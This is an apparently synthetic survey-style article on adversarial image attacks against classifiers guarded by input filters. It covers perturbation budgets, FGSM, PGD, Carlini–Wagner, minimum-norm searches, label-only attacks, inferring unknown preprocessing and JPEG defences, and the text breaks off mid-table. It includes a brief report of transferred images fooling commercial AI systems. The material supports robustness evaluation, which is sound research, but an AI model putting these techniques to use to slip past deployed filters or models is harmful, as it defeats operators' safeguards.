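# Perturbation size and attack success against input filters for adversarial images

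## Adversarial images, perturbation budgets and input filters

An adversarial image is a picture altered slightly so that a computer vision model misidentifies what it shows, while a person still sees the same thing as before. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took photographs that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled correctly, and searched for small changes that would make it label them "ostrich". The search succeeded on every image they tried. Over 64 pictures, the average change was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), which is less than two of the 255 steps in an 8-bit colour value. In tests on handwritten digits, other networks also misclassified some of the altered images, including networks trained on different data.

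Some defences change the model, usually by training it on attacked images. Others, called input filters, leave the model unchanged and clean the image before it reaches the model. A filter might compress the image, blur it, or rebuild it with a generative model, in which case it is called a purifier. Engineers like filters because they work with any classifier without retraining it. Whether a filter stops an attack depends heavily on how much the attacker may change the image.

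The defended system passes an image x through a filter g and then a model f, so it computes f(g(x)). Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) tested five filters in this arrangement in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*. A usable filter changes an image very little, so g(x) ≈ x. An adversarial image for the whole system is an x′ close to x for which f(g(x′)) differs from the true label y. The definition in Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025), *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, also requires that a human annotator give x and x′ the same label. Experiments rarely check this with people and instead rely on a small distance between the two images.

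An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack is harder because it must produce one particular answer chosen in advance. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, many successful untargeted attacks only change the label from one dog breed to another. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used targeted attacks on ImageNet for this reason in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018).

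### Four ways to measure a perturbation

The perturbation is the difference δ = x′ − x, a list of n numbers, one for each colour value. A 32×32 colour picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 of them. Four measures reduce the list to a single size:

- ℓ∞, the largest single change: max |δᵢ|
- ℓ2, the Euclidean length: √(Σ δᵢ²)
- ℓ1, the sum of the absolute changes: Σ |δᵢ|
- ℓ0, the number of values that changed at all

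The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest perturbation allowed under the experimenter's chosen measure. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) describes the most commonly adopted test as an untargeted attack at ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞ by an attacker with full access to the model. At that budget, the attacker may change every colour value at once, each by up to 8 steps out of 255. Papers write the same budget as 8, 8/255 or 0.031, depending on their colour scale.

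If all n colour values in an image change by the full ℓ∞ budget ε, the perturbation has an ℓ2 length of √(nε²) = ε√n. For a budget of 8/255 on a 32×32 image, this gives 0.0314 × 55.4 ≈ 1.74. A 224×224 image has 150,528 colour values, so a smaller budget of 4/255 allows a length of 0.0157 × 388 ≈ 6.1. An ℓ2 figure is therefore hard to interpret without the image size.

The conversion also runs in one direction only. An ℓ2 budget of 1.74 on the small image covers everything that 8/255 permits, and a great deal that it forbids. Turning one pixel from black to white, for instance, changes three values by 1 each:

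| Change to a 32×32 image | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | ℓ0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96.4 | 3,072 |
| One pixel goes from black to white | 1 | 1.73 | 3 | 3 |

The two perturbations are almost the same size in ℓ2, but the second is 32 times larger in ℓ∞ and about a thousand times smaller in ℓ0. A filter that removes isolated specks could stop the second without affecting the first. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) therefore call it meaningless, in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, to compare a defence built for ℓ∞ with one built for ℓ0.

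Even ℓ2 budgets can be hard to compare, because papers normalise them differently. Guo and colleagues divide the length of the perturbation by the length of the image. Athalye and colleagues normalise by the number of pixels, which is why a budget of 0.005 in their tables looks tiny beside 1.74.

### FGSM and PGD

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used a linear model to explain how changes of a few steps per value can overturn a confident classification. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker moves each of the n values by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the output shifts by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. Larger pictures have more values, so the same ε can produce a larger shift. With 3,072 values and ε = 8/255, the shift is about 96 times the average weight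 size. Random noise of the same size shifts the output far less because its effects mostly cancel.

Neural networks are not linear, but close to a given image they behave roughly as if they were. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) exploits this in one step. The attacker runs the image through the model and computes the loss L(x, y), a number that rises as the model gives the true label less probability. Backpropagation, the procedure that also trains networks, then yields the gradient of the loss with respect to every colour value: which way to move each one, and how much it matters. FGSM discards the "how much" and keeps the direction:

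x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Every pixel value with a nonzero gradient changes by exactly ε. At ε = 0.25, one of Goodfellow and colleagues' networks misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

The method has an obvious weakness. The gradient describes the loss at x, and after a long step it may no longer point anywhere useful. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM's designers wanted speed and did not mean it to find the smallest perturbation. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, replaced the long step with many short ones of size α, recomputing the gradient each time and clipping the result:

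xᵗ⁺¹ = Clip(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)))

Clipping enforces the budget however many steps the attack takes. With ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale, a colour value that began at 100 must stay between 92 and 108, and one that began at 250 must stay between 242 and 255, the top of the scale. Kurakin and colleagues used a step size of α = 1 and took ten steps at ε = 8.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) gave it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, is nearly the same procedure with a random starting point inside the budget:

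xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)))

Here Π is the projection, which moves any image outside the budget to the nearest one inside it. In ℓ∞, this is the value-by-value clipping just described. In ℓ2, if δ is longer than ε, the projection multiplies it by ε/‖δ‖₂, which cuts its length to ε and keeps its direction. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the desired label and subtracts the step instead of adding it, to lower the loss for that label.

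Mądry and colleagues had some evidence that PGD comes close to the best a gradient-based attack can do. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five test images, and the final losses for each image clustered tightly, with no outliers. They offered the general claim only as a conjecture. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still calls PGD the standard benchmark attack. PGD needs enough steps, usually under 100 for small images and under 1,000 for ImageNet at a perturbation budget of 8/255, according to Carlini and colleagues. They advise doubling the number to see whether more attacks succeed.

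PGD keeps the perturbation within a fixed budget but does not otherwise try to make it small. Minimum-norm attacks search for the smallest perturbation that succeeds on each image.

### What the attacker knows

In a static attack, the attacker has the model f and computes x′ against it without accounting for how the filter g will change x′. In an adaptive attack, the attacker also knows the filter and targets the combination f(g(x)). If g has usable gradients, PGD can treat the filter and model as one network. If it does not, workarounds include BPDA, which runs the real filter forwards but substitutes a differentiable approximation when computing gradients, and EOT, which averages gradients over many draws of a randomized filter.

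Other attackers have no access to the model's internals. Some can only send queries and see the confidence scores or labels that come back. They can estimate gradients or search along the boundary between two classes, but Carlini and colleagues note that this can take more than 100,000 queries. Others use a transfer attack, in which they compute the image on a model they have and then use it against the target. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues did this with plain PGD on public image encoders, and the resulting images fooled commercial systems including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

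The usual labels for these situations are unreliable. "White-box" normally means that the attacker has full knowledge of the model and filter, except for the random numbers a randomized filter draws. In Guo and colleagues' paper, "gray-box" refers to a static attack, in which the attacker knows the model but is unaware of the filter. In *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025), it refers to an adaptive attack, in which the attacker can run the filter but cannot compute gradients through it. Two "gray-box" results may therefore have almost nothing in common.

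Static results are easy to produce and tend to overstate a filter's robustness. Carlini and colleagues consider them of very limited value, following the old security principle that a defender should assume the attacker knows the design. Static results do show how a filter affects images made earlier to attack the unfiltered model, but they have a poor record as evidence of robustness against a determined attacker. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a single 2018 conference, all presented as able to withstand attackers with full knowledge. Seven relied on gradient masking, meaning that their gradients were absent or misleading, so gradient attacks failed even though adversarial images existed within the budget. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially.

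A defence can still fail even if its inventors tested it with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences, most of which had been tested this way. They concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs an attack tailored to it.

### Filter strength against perturbation size

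Every filter has to change the picture enough to remove the perturbation, but not so much that it also removes what the model needs to recognise the object. Räber and colleagues describe this trade-off for image compression. The attacker can respond to a stronger filter with a larger perturbation, but people notice large perturbations more easily.

Kurakin and colleagues measured an early version of this contest using a printer and a phone. They printed attacked ImageNet pictures, photographed the printouts and fed the photographs back to the classifier. Their "destruction rate" is the share of successful adversarial images that the classifier reads correctly again afterwards:

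| Budget (ℓ∞) | FGSM images undone | Iterated FGSM images undone |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 61.1% | 71.7% |
| 4/255 | 46.7% | 52.4% |
| 8/255 | 33.3% | 52.1% |
| 16/255 | 12.5% | 40.4% |

Each setting used only 102 pictures, so the percentages are rough, but larger perturbations clearly survived more often, even though the attack did not account for the camera. The iterated attack was much the stronger of the two on the bare model at these budgets, but it was more fragile after printing. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that its finer adjustments are easier to disturb. The camera also lowered accuracy on clean pictures by five to seven percentage points in the FGSM runs.

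Changing brightness or contrast stopped under 5% of the FGSM and iterative images at 16/255 from fooling the classifier, whereas blur, noise and JPEG encoding could stop 80–90% of those made by iterative methods. Kurakin and colleagues tested nothing above 16/255 because up to that size people see slight noise at most. This limit depends on the image. Carlini and colleagues report that an ℓ∞ change of 0.2 (51/255) makes most of the 32×32 photographs in CIFAR-10 unrecognisable.

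### Robust accuracy and attack success

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked images that the system labels correctly with the filter in place. Robust accuracy is the same count after an attack. For N test images, with xᵢ′ the attacked version of image i,

robust accuracy at ε = (number of images with f(g(xᵢ′)) = yᵢ) / N

where every xᵢ′ lies within ε of its original. When experimenters run several attacks, an image should count as robust only if all of them fail on it.

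Attack success rate is the share of attacked images on which the attacker reaches the goal, but the set of images used as the denominator varies. Suppose a system labels 80 of 100 images correctly before an untargeted attack and 60 after it, and the 20 it had wrong stay wrong. Counting only the images it first had right, the attack succeeded on 20 of 80, or 25%. Counting every image that ends up with a wrong label gives 40%. A targeted attack succeeds only when the system gives the label the attacker chose, so an attack with a targeted success rate of zero may still have severely reduced the model's accuracy.

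None of these figures means much without its budget and its attack. Mądry and colleagues tested one CIFAR-10 network, which they had trained on attacked images and used without a filter, at a single ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from an ordinarily trained copy | 86.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from a copy with the same robust training | 64.2% |
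| FGSM on the network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps, on the network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps, on the network itself | 45.8% |

The last row is the most informative, though its accuracy is only an upper bound, since a better attack might lower it further. Reporting only the second row could make this network seem almost immune.

The perturbation budget matters just as much. *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a filter-based defence, reports robust accuracy under static PGD of 76.1% at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, 68.3% at 8/255 and 58.6% at 20/255. Such figures form a robustness curve when plotted against ε. The paper treats them as an upper bound because the attacker did not know about the defence.

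A curve of attack success against budget can also expose a broken attack. Success should rise with the budget and eventually reach 100%. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, the attacker can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, so no classifier can do better than guessing. If the measured accuracy at that budget is above chance, the attack has missed adversarial images that must exist.

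## Searching for the smallest perturbation that succeeds

There are two ways to find which budgets are large enough to fool a system. One is to run a fixed-budget attack such as PGD at several values of ε, say 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, and record the success rate at each, which gives a few points on the robustness curve. The other is to search for the smallest successful perturbation of each image. This gives the whole curve, because robust accuracy at ε is the share of images whose smallest successful perturbation is larger than ε.

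Suppose the smallest successful perturbations for five images are 0, 2, 3, 5 and 9, in steps of 1/255. The first is 0 because the classifier gets that image wrong without any attack. Robust accuracy is then 80% at a budget of 0, 40% at 4, 20% at 8, and zero from 9 upwards. Papers often report only the median minimum, which is 3 here. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) object that neither a median nor a success rate at one budget shows how an attack performs at other budgets.

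Practical attacks on neural networks do not guarantee the true minimum, so the smallest perturbation an attack finds is only an upper bound.

### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner introduced their attack in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Its main version looks for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that makes the classifier give a chosen label t. Optimisers struggle with this condition because the label changes abruptly. Carlini and Wagner therefore replaced it with a penalty f that changes gradually, and minimised

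‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max(max{Zᵢ(x′) : i ≠ t} − Zₜ(x′), −κ)

The Zᵢ are the logits, the scores that the network computes for each class before converting them into probabilities. Suppose the target class, "ostrich", has a logit of 4, and the highest other logit is 9, for "dog". The penalty is then 9 − 4 = 5, and it falls as the ostrich logit gets closer to the dog logit.

The confidence margin κ sets how far the target class must lead before the penalty stops falling. The penalty stops falling at a tie when κ = 0, but when κ = 20 it keeps falling until the target, "ostrich", leads by 20.

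The constant c sets how much misclassification counts against distortion. If c is too small, the optimiser keeps the perturbation tiny and the label does not change. If c is too large, the optimiser rushes towards the target label and makes a larger perturbation than necessary. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. Above 1 it always succeeded, but with growing distortion. The attack therefore searches for the smallest c that works:

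1. Write the attacked image as x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1), which keeps every colour value between 0 and 1 whatever w is.
2. For the current c, adjust w by gradient descent for 10,000 steps.
3. If the classifier gives the target label, record the distance and try a smaller c. Otherwise, try a larger one.
4. After 20 values of c, keep the closest successful image.

The search can take 200,000 gradient steps per image. In 70% of cases, choosing the smallest working c gave a distance within 5% of that from the best possible c, and in 98% of cases it was within 30%. Some implementations, including the one in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), stop the search if c exceeds an upper limit, so a failure may only mean that the limit was too low.

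The ℓ∞ version needs a different penalty. The ℓ∞ norm depends only on the largest change, so gradient descent shrinks that change while another grows and replaces it. Carlini and Wagner instead penalised every change above a threshold, and lowered the threshold by a tenth each time all the changes were below it.

On ImageNet, the untargeted attack's ℓ2 distance averaged 0.32. Spread evenly over a 299×299 image, that changes each colour value by about a sixth of one step. Saving the image as an 8-bit file rounds each value to a whole step, which can undo the perturbation. When rounding broke an attack, Carlini and Wagner changed one value at a time until it worked again.

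Rounding is a very mild input filter, and stronger filters pose the same problem. With κ = 0, the attacked image lies just past the boundary between two labels. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out that any slight further change may then restore the original label. The smallest perturbation that fools the unfiltered model is therefore a poor choice for an attacker who expects a filter. The attacker can instead run the search on the filter and model together, or attack the model alone with a larger κ and accept more distortion.

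Carlini and Wagner measured how raising κ affects the rate at which attacks transfer between two MNIST networks. The transfer rate rose steadily from κ = 0 and levelled off near 100% at about κ = 20. When the second network was trained with defensive distillation, a method meant to resist attacks, the rate reached 100% at κ = 40. Attackers have also raised κ to get past detectors.

### DeepFool, DDN and Fast Minimum-Norm

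DeepFool saves time by treating the classifier as linear near the current image. If a linear classifier separates two classes by the sign of a score s, the nearest boundary point lies |s|/‖∇s‖₂ away, along the gradient. For example, a score of 2 and a gradient of length 4 give a distance of 0.5. DeepFool calculates this distance for the competing classes and steps towards the nearest boundary. Because the network is not linear, it repeats the calculation from the new point until the label changes. DeepFool needs no search over c, but it stops at the first success. In Carlini and Wagner's ImageNet tests, its perturbations had an average length of 0.91, almost three times that of their own attack.

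Decoupling Direction and Norm (DDN) adjusts the perturbation's direction and length separately, using the gradient to set the direction. It shrinks the length by a small percentage whenever the current image fools the model and increases it otherwise, so the search moves back and forth across the decision boundary while the direction improves.

*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor et al., 2021) applies a similar idea to all four norms. Its attack, FMN, alternates between searching for the most confident misclassification within the current ε and tightening ε while the image is adversarial. The search starts with no perturbation and an infinite ε. According to *HO-FMN* (2024), which tunes the attack's settings, this lets it explore freely at first.

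### Comparing attacks with the best known curve

Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench to test how close such searches come to the minimum. They ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, and allowed each at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. The true minima are unknown, so for each image they used the smallest perturbation that any attack found. Together, these perturbations give the best known robustness curve for each model.

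An attack's score depends on the area under its own curve. This area equals the average minimum it found, counting zero for images that the model already got wrong. For the five images above, the area is (0 + 2 + 3 + 5 + 9)/5 = 3.8. If ρ is clean accuracy and ε₀ is the budget at which the best known curve reaches zero, then

optimality = (ρε₀ − area for this attack) / (ρε₀ − area for the best known curve)

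Suppose the five minima are the best known, so that ρ = 0.8 and ε₀ = 9. A weaker attack finds perturbations of size 0, 3, 4 and 8 for the first four images and none within 9 for the last. Its area up to 9 is (0 + 3 + 4 + 8 + 9)/5 = 4.8, and its optimality is (7.2 − 4.8)/(7.2 − 3.8) ≈ 71%. An attack that matches the best known minimum on every image scores 100%. The overall score is the average over models.

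The ℓ2 results on CIFAR-10 show why a high success rate can be misleading:

| Attack | Success with no limit on ε | Optimality | Run time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDN | 100% | 92.9% | 278 |
| APGD with a search over ε | 100% | 92.9% | 709 |
| FMN | 99.5% | 90.8% | 275 |
| DeepFool (Foolbox version) | 98.6% | 40.6% | 21 |
| One gradient step, as in FGSM | 97.6% | 37.9% | 28 |

All five attacks could fool the models on nearly every image, but DeepFool and the one-step attack used much larger perturbations than necessary. APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, works within a fixed perturbation budget, ε, but it matched DDN once Cinà and colleagues added a search for the smallest ε that worked.

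Implementation mattered as much as the choice of attack. On CIFAR-10 in ℓ1, APGD scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another. The weaker version restarted from five random points instead of one and used up its passes before it could try smaller budgets. On ImageNet in ℓ2, two versions of APGD with different loss functions scored 95.9% and 36.2%.

A follow-up, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), named APGD, DDN, PDPGD and the newer σ-zero as the consistently strong attacks. σ-zero, which minimises the number of changed values (ℓ0), scored 98.4% on CIFAR-10 and 99.8% on ImageNet. No attack reached 100% overall, so running several and keeping the smallest perturbation for each image gives a tighter bound.

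### Bisection by hand

Bisection turns any fixed-budget attack into a search for the minimum. Suppose an attack succeeds on an image at 16/255, fails at 0, and has an unknown threshold of 5.3/255. Each test tries the middle of the remaining interval:

| Test | Budget (/255) | Result | Threshold lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | Success | 0 and 8 |
| 2 | 4 | Failure | 4 and 8 |
| 3 | 6 | Success | 4 and 6 |
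| 4 | 5 | Failure | 5 and 6 |
| 5 | 5.5 | Success | 5 and 5.5 |

After k tests, the interval is 16/2ᵏ steps wide, so five tests narrow it to 0.5/255. Trying every half-step between 0 and 16 would take 31 tests. If the attacker must save the image as an 8-bit file, only whole steps are possible, so the search can stop after four tests with an answer of 6/255.

### When bisection misleads

A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so if a perturbation of 5/255 fools a fixed system, a successful perturbation also exists within 8/255, whatever filter the system uses. Bisection relies on this, but each test only shows whether the attack found a successful perturbation, and a failed test doesn't prove that none exists.

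A successful attack on a system without randomness proves that the perturbation size is sufficient, because the experimenter has the image, but a failed attack may only mean that the optimiser was weak. If the attack in the example had missed a working image at 8/255, bisection would have searched only between 8/255 and 16/255 and settled on 8.5/255, more than 50% too high. Later tests could not correct the mistake because they would never go below 8/255.

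Defensive distillation caused many failures of this kind. It made the logits so large that the gradients of the output probabilities usually rounded to zero, which left earlier attacks without a usable direction. In published results, distillation had reduced attack success from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner used the logits directly and succeeded on every image. On CIFAR-10, distillation raised the average distance for targeted attacks from 0.33 to 0.60, a much smaller effect than the earlier failures suggested.

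With a randomized filter, the same image may succeed on one draw and fail on the next, so there is no single threshold, only a probability of success at each perturbation budget. An image that gets through 30% of the time will probably fail a single test, but its chance of at least one success in ten tries is 1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%. The experimenter has to choose a criterion, such as success on half of all draws, and estimate the success rate from many draws at each budget. With 100 draws, a measured rate of 30% has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, so decisions about rates close to the criterion remain unreliable.

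Some filters also make an attack's success rise and fall as ε grows. For example, a filter might round colour values to multiples of 16, while an attack that ignores the filter raises two values together. At ε = 3, one value rounds up and the label changes. At ε = 7, the other rounds up too and the label changes back. At ε = 16, further values have crossed their rounding points and the attack succeeds again. Bisection would try 8 first, record a failure and then search only above 8, missing the success at 3.

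Testing a coarse grid of budgets before bisection reveals such gaps. The experimenter should also count a success at one budget as a success at every larger one, and retry important failures with more steps, new starting points or a different attack.

### Searching with labels alone

All the attacks described so far use the model's gradients. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) showed that an attacker who sees only the final label can still search for a small perturbation. Their Boundary Attack starts from a large perturbation that already fools the model and shrinks it by trial and error, keeping each change that leaves the image misclassified.

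Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, made this search much more efficient. An untargeted attack begins by blending the original with random noise until the label changes. A targeted attack begins with a picture of the target class. Each round then has three steps:

1. A binary search between the original and the misclassified image finds a point just on the wrong side of the boundary.
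2. The attacker sends about 100 slightly different copies of that image, each shifted in a random direction u. Averaging the directions, with a plus sign where the attack succeeds and a minus sign where it fails, gives an estimate of the gradient's direction.
3. The attacker moves along this direction, halving the step until the image is misclassified, and starts the next round from there.

The number of copies grows in later rounds to make the estimate more precise. On 100 ImageNet pictures, the median ℓ2 distances were:

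| Queries per image | Boundary Attack, untargeted | HopSkipJump, untargeted | HopSkipJump, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.86 | 9.75 | 71.99 |
| 5,000 | 31.95 | 2.30 | 38.79 |
| 20,000 | 2.71 | 0.84 | 10.95 |

On a 224×224 image, a distance of 0.84 is an average change of about half a colour step per value, while 9.75 is an average change of more than six. An attacker with 1,000 queries would find this model more than ten times as robust as one with 20,000 would, so a distance from a label-only attack means little without the number of queries.

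### Unknown resizing and compression

Image classifiers usually crop or shrink a picture before reading it, and the attacker may not know how. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, measured how much this ignorance costs. They attacked an ImageNet classifier that takes 224×224 images, allowing 5,000 queries for each of 1,000 test pictures. They tuned each attack's settings and reported the best result as a mean ℓ2 distance on the original, full-sized picture. The untargeted results below are for HopSkipJump and the targeted results for QEBA, a related attack that searches among fewer directions:

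| Step before the classifier | Untargeted, step unknown | Untargeted, step known | Targeted, step unknown | Targeted, step known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – | 19.1 | – |
| Crop, 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 | 22.2 | 19.6 |
| Resize, 1024 to 224, nearest pixel | 16.5 | 3.7 | 90.5 | 19.4 |
| Resize, 1024 to 224, bilinear | 25.5 | 6.0 | 90.3 | 30.0 |
| Resize, 1024 to 224, bicubic | 20.6 | 4.5 | 91.2 | 23.8 |
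| Rounding to 4 bits per value | 9.7 | 3.1 | 56.4 | 28.8 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 | 52.7 | 21.0 |

A bilinear resize that the attacker didn't know about made the untargeted distance seven times as large. Most of that increase disappeared once the attacker knew about the resize, so the sevenfold figure alone might make resizing look like a stronger defence than it is.

With nearest-pixel resizing, the extra distance comes from changes to pixels that are discarded. The resizing keeps only about one pixel in 21, so most of an unaware attacker's perturbation has no effect on the classifier. If the attacker spreads the perturbation evenly, its total length is √21 ≈ 4.6 times that of the part that remains after resizing. Multiplying 3.6 by 4.6 gives about 16.5, which matches the measured distance.

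For cropping and resizing, Sitawarin and colleagues avoided the waste by attacking a picture already at the classifier's size. They then calculated the smallest change to the large picture that would produce the attacked small one. Resizing is a linear operation, so if M is its matrix and M⁺ the pseudo-inverse, the change is

δ = M⁺(attacked small image − original small image)

This method does not suit rounding or JPEG, so for these steps Sitawarin and colleagues passed each random test image through the filter before sending it. Applying such a filter a second time changes little, so the classifier receives almost the same image the attacker sent, and the queries test only changes that survive the filter. The attacker then backpropagates the estimated gradient through a differentiable version of the filter. A final search balances closeness to the original against closeness to the attacked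 filtered image. The weight between the two is found by bisection, much like Carlini and Wagner's c.

When the attacker knew about the JPEG step, the untargeted distance was 1.5, less than half the distance for the classifier without any filter. In the tests of nearest-pixel resizing and JPEG, the unaware attacks' distances levelled off after about 10,000 queries and never fell to those of the aware attacks. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2022), in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, had already built a label-only attack that accounts for resizing. Its untargeted distance in the nearest-pixel test was 3.9, close to the newer method's 3.7, but in the targeted QEBA test its distance was 32.2, compared with 19.4 for the newer method.

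The attacker can identify the step from labels alone. The method starts with two pictures that receive different labels and repeatedly mixes them until they differ by 1/255 in a single pixel but still get different labels. This takes about 40 queries. Almost any further change is likely to give both pictures the same label.

The attacker then guesses a filter, such as bilinear resizing to 224 pixels, and alters both pictures in ways that this filter would erase. If the guess is right, the classifier receives the same inputs as before, so the labels stay the same. If it is wrong, at least one label will probably change. Repeating the test with new alterations reduces the chance of accepting a wrong guess.

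Sitawarin and colleagues tried this on public models hosted by Hugging Face, drawing ten at random for each experiment. On average, identifying a crop took 52 queries, identifying a JPEG quality between 50 and 100 took 70, and identifying an arbitrary resize between 200 and 800 pixels took 632. Identifying a resize took about 49 when they considered only common sizes. The attacker makes these queries once and can then attack any number of images.

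Knowing the filter did not always undo the increase in perturbation size. With one neural compression method, this knowledge reduced the untargeted distance from 25.1 to 15.8 but the targeted distance only from 78.6 to 75.8. With a chain of resizing, cropping and JPEG compression, the targeted distance was 283.1 when the attacker did not know the chain and 153.7 when the attacker did. The identification method also requires that the right filter be among the guesses and that the same picture receive the same label each time. Random noise violates the second condition, and Sitawarin and colleagues cite earlier findings that a small amount of it impeded all the label-only attacks then available.

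### Budgets with more than one limit

A single ε can be too crude a description of what an attacker may do. An ℓ∞ budget lets every colour value change fully, and an ℓ1 budget allows a few very large changes. Shirian and Vadaei (2026), in *Don't Waste the Noise*, combined the two. For an image with D colour values, they required

|δᵢ| ≤ Eᵢ for every value, and Σ|δᵢ| / D ≤ b

The average limit b was 4/255, and the individual limits Eᵢ were drawn at random around 12/255. An attacker could therefore push about a third of the values to their limits, or change more of them by smaller amounts.

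Under these rules, an attack must also choose where to make its limited changes. Shirian and Vadaei used the gradient of the correct label's score on the clean image to estimate which locations mattered most, and rewarded the attack for concentrating its changes there. They tested it on ten combinations of dataset and robustly trained model, without an input filter. It succeeded on 18.0% to 54.9% of the images that the models had classified correctly before the attack, 2.5 to 17.7 percentage points more than the best of three comparable attacks under the same limits.

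The new attack placed 19–30% of its total change in the most important tenth of locations, compared with about 11% for the other attacks. A randomly shuffled importance map also helped, so part of the gain came from spreading the changes less evenly. On ImageNet, the success rate was 24.0% with no map, 29.2% with shuffled maps and 36.8% with the real one. A version of APGD adapted for ℓ1 was still stronger than the new attack in separate comparisons. The concentrated perturbations distorted the images more by perceptual measures, even though the total change was no larger.

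With two limits, the minimum for an image is a boundary made up of pairs of limits, because a tighter limit on each value may require a larger total change. An experimenter can trace this boundary by fixing one limit and bisecting on the other. Scaling both limits together reduces the search to a single number, but the resulting threshold holds only for that ratio between the limits. Halving the limits here, for example, gives an average of 2/255 and individual limits around 6/255.

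## JPEG compression

JPEG, the most widely used lossy image format, makes files smaller by discarding detail that people hardly notice. Adversarial perturbations are also hard to notice, so compressing and decompressing an image before classification might remove them. An attacker can respond by making the perturbation larger or shaping it to survive compression.

### How JPEG discards detail

JPEG compression has four main steps:

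1. Convert the red, green and blue values into one brightness channel and two colour channels, and average each colour channel over 2×2 squares.
2. Cut each channel into blocks of 8×8 values.
3. Apply the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the 64 values in a block as 64 coefficients. Each coefficient gives the strength of one wave pattern, from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard.
4. Divide each coefficient by a step size and round the result to a whole number.

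For a block B, the coefficient for the wave pattern numbered (u, v) is

C(u,v) = ¼ α(u) α(v) Σₓ Σᵧ B(x,y) cos((2x+1)uπ/16) cos((2y+1)vπ/16)

where α(0) = 1/√2, every other α is 1, and all four indices run from 0 to 7. To rebuild the picture, the decoder multiplies each whole number by its step size and reverses the other steps. Most of the loss comes from the rounding.

The step sizes are larger for fine patterns, which people see less well, and they grow as the quality setting falls. These are three of the 64 steps for the brightness channel:

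| Coefficient | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat tone | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| A coarse pattern | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| The finest pattern | 50 | 99 | 198 |

Suppose a coefficient has a value of 2 and a step size of 6. JPEG divides 2 by 6, rounds 0.33 to 0, and returns 0. The result changes only when a perturbation pushes the coefficient past 3:

| Perturbation | Coefficient | Divided by 6 | Returned as |
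|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| +0.9 | 2.9 | 0.48 | 0 |
| +1.1 | 3.1 | 0.52 | 6 |
| +6.9 | 8.9 | 1.48 | 6 |
| +7.1 | 9.1 | 1.52 | 12 |

A change of 0.9 disappears, but a change of 1.1 becomes a change of 6. In the other direction, the nearest boundary is at −3, so the attacker would need a change of more than 5.

The attacker's budget limits how much each pixel value can change, but the resulting change in a coefficient also depends on the pattern of the perturbation. If an attack shifts every brightness value in a block by ε with random signs, each coefficient typically shifts by about ε. If the signs instead follow one wave pattern, that pattern's coefficient shifts by 6.5ε to 8ε. At ε = 1/255 (one brightness level) and quality 75, the random attack moves few coefficients across a rounding boundary. The aligned attack is certain to move its coefficient across one if that coefficient's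 step size is 6.

### The first test at several perturbation sizes

Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, were the first to vary the perturbation size against JPEG. They used OverFeat, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and attacked every picture in the ImageNet validation set with FGSM. The attack was static. They then compressed the attacked images at quality 75:

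| Budget (ℓ∞) | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy after JPEG | Share of lost accuracy restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 23% | 48% | 71% |
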